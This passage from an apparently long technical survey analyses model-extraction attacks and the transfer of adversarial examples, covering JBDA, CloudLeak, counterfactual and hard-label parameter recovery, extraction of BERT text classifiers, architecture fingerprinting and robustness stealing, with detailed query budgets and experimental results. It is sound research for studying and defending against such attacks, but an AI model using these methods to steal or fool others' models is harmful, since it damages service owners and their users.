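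Counterfactuals come close to giving the attacker what CloudLeak's linear argument assumes. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a single counterfactual can reveal a linear victim completely if the service uses Euclidean distance. For the victim $3a - b$ and the input $(0.5, 0.6)$, the nearest boundary point is $(0.23, 0.69)$. The move from the input to that point is $(-0.27, 0.09)$, which is proportional to the weights $(3, -1)$, and the boundary is the line through that point perpendicular to the move.

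If the service instead measures distance by the largest change to any component, as FGSM does, the nearest boundary point is $(0.275, 0.825)$. Both inputs move by 0.225, so the move reveals only the signs of the weights. Otto and colleagues show that $p + 1$ counterfactuals are enough in such cases.

Gaikwad's experiments used logistic regressions as both victim and surrogate on seven tasks. To reduce the surrogate's disagreement with the victim to 2%, an attacker with counterfactuals needed between 5 and 200 times fewer queries than one with labels for random inputs. In the abstract, Gaikwad presents the factor of 200 as an advantage over a published label-only attack, but the results include that attack, ActiveThief, on only one task. ActiveThief queries the inputs the surrogate is least certain about. On that task, disagreement after 200 queries was 9.5% with labels for random inputs,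 5.3% with ActiveThief and 1.8% with counterfactuals.

Otto and colleagues' result implies that one of those 200 counterfactuals should have been enough to recover the victim. Gaikwad's attacker trained a surrogate on the answers instead of solving for the hyperplane, so the experiments greatly understate how much an attacker can learn from such answers. Experiments with other surrogate attacks may understate it too, because ordinary training uses a boundary point's label but not the fact that the point lies on the boundary.

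Counterfactuals also help with decision trees, which JBDA copied badly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) queries the centre of a region and asks for the nearest point in that region with a different label. This point differs from the centre only in the inputs that must cross a threshold, so it identifies the threshold, whereas a JBDA step changes every pixel at once. The attacker splits the region there and repeats until no region contains two labels. The copy then matches the victim everywhere, but the number of queries can grow very quickly. If a tree has three thresholds on each of ten inputs, the worst case is on the order of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, queries.

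### Following the boundary of a neural network

Hard labels can also be enough to recover a deep network's parameters. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) describe such an attack in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. It works on networks of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where some neuron switches on or off.

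The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search, then follows the boundary until it bends. From the tilt of the flat pieces on either side of the bend, the attacker can learn about the weights of the neuron that switched. By combining several bends from the same neuron, the attacker can recover its weights up to scale, and then work through the network layer by layer. Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly a million parameters from a network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

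This attack works as CloudLeak's linear argument describes, because its points are actually on the victim's boundary. The attacker verifies each point with the victim's labels and needs no perturbation to transfer. However, the attack takes a very large number of queries. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 components, so measuring the tilt of one flat piece point by point would take over 30,000 labels even at ten labels per point, and the attack needs much finer precision than ten labels give. Many image services also accept only whole grey levels from 0 to 255, which limits how precisely anyone can locate the boundary. JBDA and CloudLeak attackers use a few thousand queries, but they do not know how far each queried image is from the victim's boundary.

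### Why perturbations transfer

Because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, it would produce the same perturbation for the surrogate and the victim if their gradients had the same sign at every pixel. Papernot and colleagues therefore tested whether the signs are related. For each pixel $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of images for which the surrogate's sign is positive, $q_i$ the share for the victim, and $r_i$ the share for which both are positive. If the two were independent, $r_i$ would equal $p_i q_i$. With $N$ images, the test adds up the departures from this:

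$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(r_i N - p_i q_i N)^2}{p_i q_i N}.$$

The result was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the digit surrogates, compared with 596 for random signs. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the signs are highly correlated.

The test shows that a relationship exists, but a large value does not mean a strong one, because the statistic grows with the number of images. If $N$ was 10,000, the number of MNIST test images, positive and negative signs were equally common, and the relationship was equally strong at all 784 pixels, a value of 61,403 would mean that the two signs matched about 59% of the time. The highest value would mean about 61%, compared with 50% by chance. The squared terms would also be large if the signs tended to be opposite, but plots of the matching frequencies rule this out for pixels in the centre of the image, where the digit is. Matches there became more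 common as the surrogate trained, and surrogates with lower transfer had fewer of them.

Perturbations can transfer even when only 59% of their signs are correct. In the earlier linear model with 784 inputs, FGSM moved the sum by $784\,\varepsilon m$ and random changes moved it by about $28\,\varepsilon m$. With 59% of the signs correct, the correct signs outnumber the incorrect ones by 18% of the total, so the sum moves by about $141\,\varepsilon m$. This is five times the effect of random noise but less than a fifth of the effect of an attack with full knowledge of the victim. This would explain why transferred perturbations work and why they have to be so large.

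Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) give a more general account in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. If a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ follows the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss $L_v$ rises by about

$$\varepsilon \, \|\nabla L_v\| \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Transfer therefore depends on how steep the victim's loss is and how well the gradients align. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss surface varies with its training data, because a perturbation fitted to the peculiarities of one surrogate is less likely to suit another model.

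Good gradient alignment does not guarantee that a given example transfers. The surrogate $2a - b$ has an alignment ($\cos\varphi$) of 0.99 with two victims, one that scores $1.5a - b$ and one that scores $3a - b$. At $(0.5, 0.6)$ their scores are 0.15 and 0.9. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ lowers the first score by 0.5, which flips the label. It lowers the second by 0.8 because that victim is steeper, but the input starts too far from the boundary for the label to flip. In the earlier four-input example, the alignment was only 0.14 and the perturbation raised the victim's score.

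Transfer would be fragile if only one direction worked on each model. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, show why many can. Suppose a step of length $\varepsilon$ straight along the gradient $g$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|$, but a rise of $\gamma$ is enough to cause an error. To a first approximation, the number of perpendicular directions that each achieve this is at most

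$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|g\|}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

If the direct step is five times as effective as necessary, up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions work. The more such directions each model has, the more likely two models are to share some. On digit images, Tramèr and colleagues found spaces of about 25 dimensions in which adversarial examples transferred between two networks.

They also found that the boundaries of different models trained on the same task were close together, even in directions unrelated to an attack. This supports CloudLeak's assumption that a query near one model's boundary is near the other's, but only if the surrogate has already learned the task. The same paper constructs tasks on which both models are vulnerable to adversarial examples but the examples do not transfer between them, so vulnerability does not guarantee transfer.

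These accounts describe how two models are similar but not why they become similar. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that images contain faint patterns that help predict the class but mean nothing to people. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that changes these patterns affects every network that uses them.

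To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs until a trained network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the labels were mostly wrong, and a dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the classes were random, the visible content could not have helped, so the network must have learned from the perturbations.

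If all of CloudLeak's queries transferred, they would look much like the training set in the experiment, with images of one class labelled as another. The result suggests that training on them need not ruin the surrogate. But in the experiment, one network made the perturbations and a different network learned the useful patterns in them. In CloudLeak, the surrogate makes the perturbations itself, so it would mostly be training on patterns that it already uses. The victim's labels may still be valuable in the early rounds, when the surrogate has features from pre-training but has not yet learned to match them to the victim's classes. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) builds an extraction attack on the same interpretation, adding perturbations as features to draw more information from the victim.

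### What a label teaches

Neither Papernot and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues distinguish between a perturbation that transfers and one that yields a useful label, but a perturbation can transfer without yielding a useful label. For example, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ on the surrogate $2a - b$ moves $(0.5, 0.6)$ to $(0.3, 0.8)$, where the surrogate predicts class 2. The victim $1.5a - b$ has a score of $-0.35$ there and also predicts class 2, so the perturbation transfers, but the attacker receives the label that the surrogate had already predicted.

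The victim $3a - b$ has a score of 0.1 at the same point and outputs class 1, so the perturbation fails as an attack. But using it as a query shows that the surrogate is wrong at that point. Training on the victim's label will increase the weight on $a$ relative to $b$, which moves the surrogate closer to the victim.

A label that matches the surrogate's prediction can still be informative. If the attacker knows that the victim's score has the form $wa - b$, an answer of class 2 at $(0.3, 0.8)$ rules out every $w$ above 2.67. The query is useful because the attacker could not have predicted the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, FGSM reaches $(0.2, 0.9)$ instead, and every victim with $w$ below 4.5 returns class 2. This example fools both victims, which makes it a better attack but a less informative query, because the attacker cannot tell from the answer which of the two victims they face.

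Otto and colleagues give an exact version of this test for linear victims. The labels received so far limit the weights the victim could have. If all of these possible weights give an input the same label, querying it gives the attacker no new information, and the attacker can check this with a standard linear program. In the example, once the victim labels $(0.3, 0.8)$ as class 2, its label for $(0.2, 0.9)$ is certain. The active learner behind Gaikwad's label-only result also queries only inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree.

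For fooling the victim, agreement among the candidates is an advantage. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many queries an attacker needs before they can do at least half as much damage as someone who knows the victim completely. They modelled their definition on JBDA, so the attacker first queries the victim and then has to produce perturbations without further access. Let $P$ be the largest share of possible trained victims on which any single way of perturbing inputs would succeed. For an attacker who must succeed with 99% probability, the number of queries is at least

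$$\log_2 \frac{0.99}{P}.$$

The attacker needs at least ten queries if no single method works on more than one victim in 1,000, but the lower bound is zero if one method works on 99% of them. Perturbations that transfer between independently trained models are close to the second case, so the attacker may need few queries or none. Głuch and Urbanke prove that some victims require many more queries. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the number grows in proportion to the size of its training set. Their proof concerns an artificial task in two dimensions, so it does not show that nearest-neighbour classifiers of real images are equally hard to attack.

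The value of a label can also be expressed as a number. Suppose the victim has two classes, and the attacker's best estimate before sending a query is that it will transfer with probability $t$. On average, the label then provides

$$H(t) = -t\log_2 t - (1-t)\log_2(1-t)$$

bits of information about the victim. This is 1 bit at $t = 0.5$, 0.47 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. It is also low when transfer is very unlikely, because the attacker can then predict the failure. If 95% of 2,000 queries transfer, and the attacker expected that rate, all the labels together provide at most about 573 bits. A high transfer rate is therefore a good sign in a finished surrogate that the attacker will use to fool the victim. During training, it means that most of the queries are telling the attacker what the surrogate already predicts.

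The formula has limits. With 43 road signs, the victim may assign a third class, so a label can carry more than five bits, and scores can carry even more. Unpredictable answers are also not always useful, as the failure of random-noise queries in the JBDA experiments suggests. This may help explain why perturbed queries did not reliably beat plain images in Liang and colleagues' tests, even though the two models seldom gave the same label to an adversarial example.

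An attacker who wants both a good surrogate and successful adversarial examples should therefore use small perturbations for the queries, so that the victim's labels are hard to predict, and larger ones for the final attack. JBDA's usual step sizes follow this pattern, but the plus sign in its update formula tends to make the next label easier to predict.

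## Experiments on what makes perturbations transfer to the victim

Papernot and colleagues changed one part of JBDA at a time to test how its design affects transfer. To save queries to MetaMind, they attacked a digit classifier they had trained themselves. They used nine surrogates, each trained from 150 MNIST seeds over six rounds, and made the adversarial examples with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

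The table lists the number of filters in each convolutional layer, the number of neurons in each hidden fully connected layer, and the results in percent. Surrogate A has the same architecture as the victim.

| Surrogate | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Accuracy, 2 rounds | Accuracy, 6 rounds | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32, 64 | 200, 200 | 30.50 | 82.81 | 75.74 |
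| F | 32, 64 | 200 | 68.67 | 79.19 | 64.28 |
| G | 32, 64 | none | 72.88 | 78.31 | 61.17 |
| H | 32 | 200, 200 | 56.70 | 74.67 | 63.44 |
| L | 32 | 1000, 200 | 67.73 | 75.43 | 65.95 |
| M | 32 | 200, 200 (sigmoid) | 62.64 | 76.04 | 62.00 |
| I | none | 200, 200, 200 | 57.68 | 71.25 | 43.48 |
| J | none | 1000, 200 | 64.39 | 68.99 | 47.03 |
| K | none | 1000, 500, 200 | 58.53 | 70.75 | 54.45 |

Some pairs of surrogates differ in only one respect. L is J with an added convolutional layer, and its transfer rate is 19 points higher. M is H with a different activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output), and their transfer rates are within two points of each other. The surrogate that copied the victim's architecture exactly had a transfer rate about 10 points higher than the next best surrogate, but an attacker who does not know the architecture cannot rely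 on matching it.

The experiment uses only one victim, so it cannot show why convolutional layers help. They may produce better surrogates for images in general, or they may help only because this victim has them too.

An attacker who compared the surrogates' accuracy after two rounds would have ranked A last, by 26 points, but A finished with the highest accuracy and transfer rate. A also scored lowest of the nine in the test of whether gradient signs are related. G scored highest, but its transfer rate was more than 14 points below A's, so an attacker cannot use that test to rank surrogates.

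Papernot and colleagues conclude that architecture has a limited impact on transfer. The 32-point range only weakly supports this, but their results for larger perturbations fit it better. As they increased $\varepsilon$, the transfer rates of the eight surrogates that did not copy the victim levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21%.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

In their follow-up, Papernot and colleagues measured transfer between models that had never queried each other. They split the MNIST training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained five models of each kind, one per set. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, adversarial examples made on one logistic regression fooled the others more than 94% of the time. The rate between neural networks was at least 49%. SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were more resistant to examples made on models of their own kind.

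They then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images and exchanged adversarial examples between the models, mostly at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made on. The decision tree was the easiest, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29%. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on the logistic regression. A majority vote of all five models gave limited protection, since it still misclassified 44.14% of the logistic regression's examples.

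The source models are not fully comparable, because Papernot and colleagues could not match the size of the decision tree's perturbations to the rest. The decision tree's perturbations changed the image by 1.05% on average, compared with 11.5% for most of the other models, which may explain some of the lowest transfer rates.

The 49% transfer rate between unrelated neural networks gives a rough idea of the baseline missing from the commercial tests. An attacker with 10,000 labelled digits could reach that rate without querying the victim.

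### Step size, rounds and perturbation size

The augmentation step $\lambda$ has a large effect on how often small perturbations transfer. When Papernot and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the transfer rate at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ fell from 22.35% to 10.82%. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the rate fell only from 85.22% to 82.07%.

Extra rounds of JBDA also matter more for small perturbations. They raised transfer by 3 to 9 points for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.3, but lowered it by less than a point for 0.4 and above. A large enough perturbation seems to work with almost any reasonable surrogate, so tests at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ or 0.5 can hide differences between surrogates that matter to an attacker who needs the change to be hard to see.

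Papernot and colleagues advise against going above $\varepsilon = 0.4$ on digits, because transfer barely improves and the changes become more obvious. Their own method changes a few pixels by a large amount, and it transfers better when it changes more of them. Changing 56 of the 784 pixels gave an average transfer rate of 14.70% across the surrogates, and changing 224 gave 55.53%. Reducing the change to each pixel from 1 to 0.7 roughly halved the rate. When the total change was the same, for example 0.4 on every pixel or 1 on 40% of them, their method was neither consistently better nor consistently worse than FGSM.

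A given $\varepsilon$ is more effective on larger images. For the same $\varepsilon$ below 0.3, perturbations transferred more often on road signs than on digits. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the size of the images. A road-sign image has 3,072 components, nearly four times as many as a digit, so FGSM makes nearly four times as much total change.

### Whether more accurate surrogates transfer better

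Papernot and colleagues claim, based on three road-sign surrogates, that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. They trained C and E from 1,000 seeds and report an accuracy of 71.42%. They trained D from 500 seeds, and it reached only 60.12%, but adversarial examples made on D transferred about as often as those made on C and E, or more often.

C and D have the same layers, so comparing them isolates the effect of the seeds. Halving the number of seeds lowered accuracy by 11 points but apparently did not reduce transfer. But this comparison uses only one pair of networks, and another training run might have given a different result.

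The correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and transfer rate across the nine digit surrogates, calculated from the published table, comes mostly from differences between groups. The three surrogates without convolutional layers have low accuracy and an average transfer rate of 48.3%. The five that have convolutional layers but do not copy the victim are more accurate and average 63.4%. Surrogate A, which does copy the victim, has the highest accuracy and transfer rate. Within the group of five, the correlation is about $-0.26$, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few surrogates. Their accuracies also span less than five percentage points, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

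A surrogate's accuracy can therefore help an attacker reject an unsuitable architecture, but it helps little in choosing among suitable ones. The step-size experiment is better evidence for this than the road-sign results because it kept the architecture and the victim the same. Changing $\lambda$ altered the surrogate's accuracy by no more than 3% but halved transfer at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

*Efficient Model Extraction* (2024) also distinguishes a surrogate's accuracy from how well its boundary aligns with the victim's, and attributes failed transfers to poor alignment.

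### Text classifiers

Experiments on text classifiers provide further evidence that extracted models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well their adversarial examples transfer to the victim. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, attacked four victim classifiers built on BERT, a public language model that developers fine-tune for their own tasks. Two classified reviews as positive or negative, and two sorted texts by topic.

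The surrogates also started from BERT. He et al. trained them on the victim's answers to unperturbed product reviews or news articles, sending either as many queries as the victim had training examples or five times as many. They then used the surrogate's gradient to find the most influential words in a text, added typing errors to those words, and tested the altered text on the victim.

The table gives the surrogate's accuracy, followed by the transfer rate, in percent. In the hard-label test, He and colleagues used the smaller budget.

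| Victim | Smaller budget (queries) | Smaller budget | Five times as many | Hard labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | 85.3 / 48.6 | 85.8 / 47.3 | 84.6 / 40.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | 94.1 / 35.5 | 95.0 / 43.3 | 93.7 / 21.6 |
| AG news | 112,000 | 90.5 / 47.5 | 92.3 / 53.6 | 90.0 / 33.0 |
| Blog posts | 7,098 | 88.2 / 64.9 | 92.8 / 76.5 | 85.6 / 51.4 |

More queries raised transfer by 6 to 12 points for three of the victims, but not for Trustpilot, where the surrogate's accuracy also barely changed. An attacker can obtain a surrogate whose adversarial examples transfer without perturbing the queries. The attack on the blog classifier would have cost about seven dollars at Google's prices.

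Replacing scores with hard labels lowered the surrogates' accuracy by at most 2.6 points, but it lowered their transfer rates by 8 to 15 points. If this also holds for images, JBDA loses some transfer by using only hard labels, and an attacker with access to scores would do better to use the scores.

He and colleagues also varied the size of BERT on the news task. The four surrogates had similar accuracy, from 89.9% to 91.0%, but their transfer rates ranged from 37.2% to 59.3%. Against a victim built on the larger BERT, a surrogate of the same size reached 59.3% and a smaller one 42.7%. Against a victim built on the smaller BERT, a surrogate of the same size reached 47.5% and a larger one 37.2%. Matching the victim's size raised transfer by 10 to 17 points, and a larger surrogate did not always transfer better.

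The paper's evidence that extraction itself improves transfer is weaker. He and colleagues' gradient-based typing errors transferred better in every case than three attacks that do not use gradients. But the transfer rates of those three attacks also change with the number of extraction queries, so He and colleagues probably ran them on the surrogate too. If so, the comparison shows the benefit of using the surrogate's gradient, not of training the surrogate on the victim's answers.

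### Identifying the network behind a victim

If matching the victim's architecture helps, an attacker would benefit from identifying it first. Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) used adversarial examples to do this in *Stealing the Invisible*. An image made to fool one network may fool another into predicting a different wrong class, and their method relies on this limit of transfer.

They worked with 27 public pre-trained networks, including AlexNet, several versions of VGG and ResNet, and two vision transformers, which are image classifiers of a newer design. For each one, they fine-tuned ten copies on CIFAR-10 and recorded how the copies classified 1,000 adversarial images. To identify an unknown victim, the attacker:

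1. Measures how long the victim takes to answer, and rules out networks that are usually faster or slower.
2. Selects the five adversarial images on which the remaining candidates differ most.
3. Sends these images to the victim and compares its scores for the top five classes with the average scores of each candidate.
4. Picks the candidate that is the closest match for the most images.

On 135 test victims, the method identified the right network 88.8% of the time on average with fewer than 20 queries, while earlier work had needed at least 100. The test victims had all their layers fine-tuned, so the method does not depend on the victim keeping the public weights.

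Hard labels would probably not be enough, because copies of the same network often gave different top classes to the same adversarial image. Shukla and colleagues used the top five scores for this reason. Timing could also be less reliable on a commercial service. Shukla and colleagues served the victims through their own interface and measured the candidates the same way, but an attacker would not know what hardware a provider uses or how busy it is.

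For CloudLeak, the result suggests that building the surrogate on the identified network may work better than following Yu and colleagues' advice to pick a complex network pre-trained on a related task. Shukla and colleagues did not test whether examples from such a surrogate transfer better.

### Victims trained to resist perturbations

Papernot and colleagues had hardened Google's model with only a crude version of adversarial training, so they tested a proper version on their own victims. After each batch of digits, they made FGSM examples from the victim's current gradient and trained the victim on those too. They trained one victim at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and another at 0.3. The table gives the percentage of FGSM examples that succeeded.

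| Training $\varepsilon$ | Attack $\varepsilon$ | Made on surrogate, tested on victim | Made on victim, tested on victim | Made on surrogate, tested on surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 38.54 | 10.12 | 94.91 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 71.25 | 43.29 | 99.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.31 | 0.91 | 93.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 10.30 | 29.56 | 99.48 |

At an attack size of 0.3, perturbations computed from the surrogate's gradient fooled the weakly trained victim 38.54% of the time. An attacker with full access, using FGSM on the victim's own gradient, fooled it only 10.12% of the time. The training had made the victim's gradient misleading near ordinary digits, but other perturbations could still cross its decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues call this *gradient masking*.

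Stronger training largely stopped the attack, reducing the transfer rate to 1.31% for perturbations of the size used in training and to 10.30% for slightly larger ones. The test favoured the defence because the attacker used the same one-step method that the victim had trained on. Projected gradient descent on the surrogate might have done better.

Training on labels from a robust victim did not make the surrogates robust, with error rates of at least 93.55% on adversarial examples crafted against them. Their gradients therefore pointed to weaknesses that the strongly trained victim no longer had.

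Defensive distillation failed against JBDA in much the same way as weak adversarial training. The defender trains a network on another network's softened class probabilities, then uses it without the softening, which makes its scores extreme and its gradients tiny. Papernot and colleagues tried three levels of softening, or temperatures (5, 10 and 100). At each one, distillation blocked FGSM on the victim's own gradient but not FGSM on a surrogate.

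For example, suppose distillation multiplies the scores of the two-input classifier with score $2a - b$ by 100. At $(0.5, 0.6)$ the score rises from 0.4 to 40, and the probability of class 1 differs from 1 by about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, which a computer normally rounds to zero. FGSM then has no gradient to follow. But the label still changes at the same inputs, so an attacker can train a surrogate on the labels and get a usable gradient from it.

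Some defences that hide gradients are harder to get around. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, report that surrogates trained on labels made several such defences look more secure than they were. One of these defences randomly deletes parts of the input, and another converts each pixel value into a series of on-off signals.

Their own attack broke these defences by using the victim's raw scores. They added random noise of different strengths to the images they wanted the victim to misclassify, and trained a surrogate to reproduce the victim's scores on the noisy copies. The noise rarely has to change the label, because small changes in the scores show which directions lower the correct class's score. The attack also tests each perturbation on the victim and adjusts those that fail, so its success rate does not measure transfer alone.

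### Training a surrogate to be robust

An attacker may need a robust surrogate to attack a robust victim, so that both models are vulnerable to similar perturbations. In *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, Li, Xu and colleagues tested whether existing extraction attacks can produce a robust surrogate. They measured *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker perturbs them. The victim was a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker could use 5,000 images.

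Perturbed queries should help a surrogate become robust when the victim is robust. Most of them fail to transfer to such a victim, so training on its answers amounts to adversarial training. One set of JBDA results partly supports this. The finished surrogate had a robust accuracy of 12.08%, compared with 1.92% for a surrogate trained on plain images. But its accuracy on ordinary images was only 63.96%, compared with 74.12%, and its robustness had declined before training ended.

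Li and colleagues found that CloudLeak's queries did no better than plain images and yielded almost no robustness. They explain that the adversarial examples transferred poorly to the victim and so acted like ordinary images. But they made all the examples in advance, whereas Yu and colleagues make new ones each round with the updated surrogate, so the result may understate what the full CloudLeak attack can do.

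Li and colleagues replace adversarial examples with *uncertain examples*, which the surrogate scores almost equally for every class. If $p_i$ is the surrogate's score for class $i$, they want

$$\max_i p_i - \min_i p_i \le \delta$$

for a small $\delta$. An adversarial example can end up well inside a wrong class, and training on many of them tends to lower ordinary accuracy and cause overfitting. An uncertain example lies where the surrogate's classes meet, so whichever label the victim returns will shift the surrogate's boundary. Li and colleagues report that their attack, which needs only hard labels, beat JBDA on CIFAR-10 by 13 points in robust accuracy and 8 points in ordinary accuracy.

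Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, argue that uncertain examples cluster at the few points where all the classes meet and miss the rest of the boundary. They instead use *high-entropy examples*, which maximize the entropy of the surrogate's scores, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. They also drop the limit on how far each pixel may change, because the queries do not have to look natural.

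As written, however, the two objectives are the same. To make an uncertain example, the attacker minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the surrogate's scores and a uniform distribution $u$ over the $K$ classes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, u) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{1/K} = \log K - H(p).$$

Since $\log K$ is constant, minimizing the divergence maximizes the entropy. The two methods would differ if the code calculated $\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p)$ instead. This divergence becomes very large when any class has a score near zero, so minimizing it pushes the query towards a tie between all the classes.

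Yuan and colleagues' own test suggests that removing the pixel limit matters more than changing the objective. With both changes, one surrogate reached a robust accuracy of 18.98%. Restoring the objective for uncertain examples lowered it to 18.26%, while restoring the pixel limit lowered it to 15.90%.

They also compared the three kinds of query, using either 5,000 CIFAR-100 photographs or images from a generator that the attacker trains using the surrogate. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent. The robust accuracies in the two columns come from different attacks, so they are comparable only within a column.

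| Queries | From photographs | From generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 34.76 / 20.32 | 67.78 / 27.89 |
| Uncertain examples | 43.98 / 15.78 | 74.24 / 34.41 |
| High-entropy examples | 49.38 / 19.60 | 77.86 / 39.51 |

Adversarial examples gave the most robust but least accurate surrogate when made from photographs, and were worst on both measures when made from generated images. The experiments with generated images used a far larger budget of 38.4 million queries, thousands of times what JBDA and CloudLeak used.

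Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the robust surrogate's adversarial examples transfer to the victim. The table gives the success rate of projected gradient descent, in percent, at three perturbation sizes, the largest about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. DFME and DFMS-HL are earlier extraction attacks designed only for accuracy.

| Source of the gradient | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
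| The victim itself | 13.54 | 31.25 | 49.02 |
| Robust model trained on the victim's data | 10.27 | 24.33 | 40.44 |
| DFME surrogate | 3.71 | 9.06 | 15.80 |
| DFMS-HL surrogate | 6.11 | 14.52 | 23.93 |
| Yuan and colleagues' surrogate | 10.54 | 24.59 | 39.25 |

These rates are not comparable with those for JBDA, because they seem to leave out images that the victim already misclassified. At 8/255, for example, the victim's accuracy fell from 82.57% to 51.31%, a drop that matches the reported success rate of 31.25%.

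The robust surrogate was far better than the DFME and DFMS-HL surrogates at every size and came fairly close to an attack with full access to the victim. Robustness is a likely reason, but the attacks also differ in how they generate and label their queries, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. The surrogate did about as well as a robust model trained independently on the victim's training data, so an attacker who already had that data would have gained almost nothing from the 38.4 million queries.

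## Laboratory comparisons with other ways of choosing queries

An attacker can query the victim model with a perturbed image, another real image, one selected from a large collection or one made by a generator. The attacker can also get a better surrogate from the same answers by improving how it is trained. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of each choice because the researchers own the victim and can train many surrogates against it.

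In *PRADA*, a paper better known for its detector, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) reran JBDA on digits and road signs and tried to improve it. Their victim models were about 98% accurate on digits and 95% on road signs. Each JBDA attack started with ten real images per class and used roughly 100,000 queries, over ten times as many as the longest JBDA attack on a commercial service. The attacker also knew the victim's architecture, which JBDA does not require. This probably raised the transfer rates, since in a separate test on digits, adversarial examples transferred less well for 19 of 20 mismatched pairs of architectures than for matched ones.

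Juuti and colleagues scored agreement as an average over classes, so that rare road signs count as much as common ones. Their main measure of transfer, *targeted transfer*, counts only adversarial examples that the victim assigns to the wrong class the attacker chose. This is harder to achieve than ordinary transfer. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. The table gives agreement and targeted transfer in percent.

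| Attack | Digits, agreement | Digits, targeted transfer | Road signs, agreement | Road signs, targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBDA, real seeds only | 40.0 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Tuned training, real seeds only | 82.9 | 6.5 | 32.0 | 16.9 |
| JBDA, all queries | 95.1 | 10.6 | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| Tuned training, steps towards random classes | 97.9 | 39.3 | 47.6 | 84.8 |
| Tuned training, random colour shifts | – | – | 62.5 | 27.5 |

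The paper reports a gain of up to 46 points in "prediction accuracy". This is a gain in agreement, and it comes from the colour shifts on road signs. The paper also reports gains of 29 to 44 points in transfer, which are for targeted transfer and come from the steps towards random classes.

### Better training

JBDA trains the surrogate for ten passes over the data in each round, at a fixed learning rate. With only 100 digits, ten passes is very little training. Juuti and colleagues instead tried 30 combinations of learning rate and number of passes, with up to 320 passes. They tested each combination by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the labelled seeds, checking the result on the remaining fifth and repeating this for every fifth. They also used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting.

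None of this requires extra queries. On digits, it raised agreement from 40.0% to 82.9% before the attacker had sent any perturbed images.

Tuning also explains much of the improvement in transfer. When Juuti and colleagues combined tuned training with JBDA's ordinary gradient step, targeted transfer on digits rose from 10.6% to 28.3%, which is about 18 points of the total 29-point improvement. Steps towards random classes added another 4 points, and a larger step size may account for the rest. On road signs, tuning contributed about 18 points of the 44-point improvement, and steps towards random classes contributed 17.

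These shares are approximate because the runs are not fully comparable. For example, the colour-shift attack has a targeted transfer rate of 9.5% in one of the paper's comparisons and 27.5% in another.

### Steps towards random classes

Juuti and colleagues describe JBDA's augmentation as an FGSM step, which moves an input towards another class. This is the minus step from the earlier two-input example and has the opposite sign to the published formula. Their results therefore apply to a version of JBDA that moves queries towards the surrogate's boundary.

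That version has its own weakness, because the new points start to overlap after the first step if the surrogate changes little between rounds. Juuti and colleagues show this happening with minus steps in a toy problem with two inputs and three classes.

To avoid this, they pick a random class $c$ for each new input and lower the surrogate's loss for that class:

$$x' = x - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, c)\big).$$

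Different choices of $c$ move copies of the same image in different directions. Juuti and colleagues also divided each step into several smaller ones and recomputed the gradient between them. They quadrupled the set of inputs in each round, so 100 seeds become 102,400 queries in five rounds instead of ten.

### Colour shifts without a gradient

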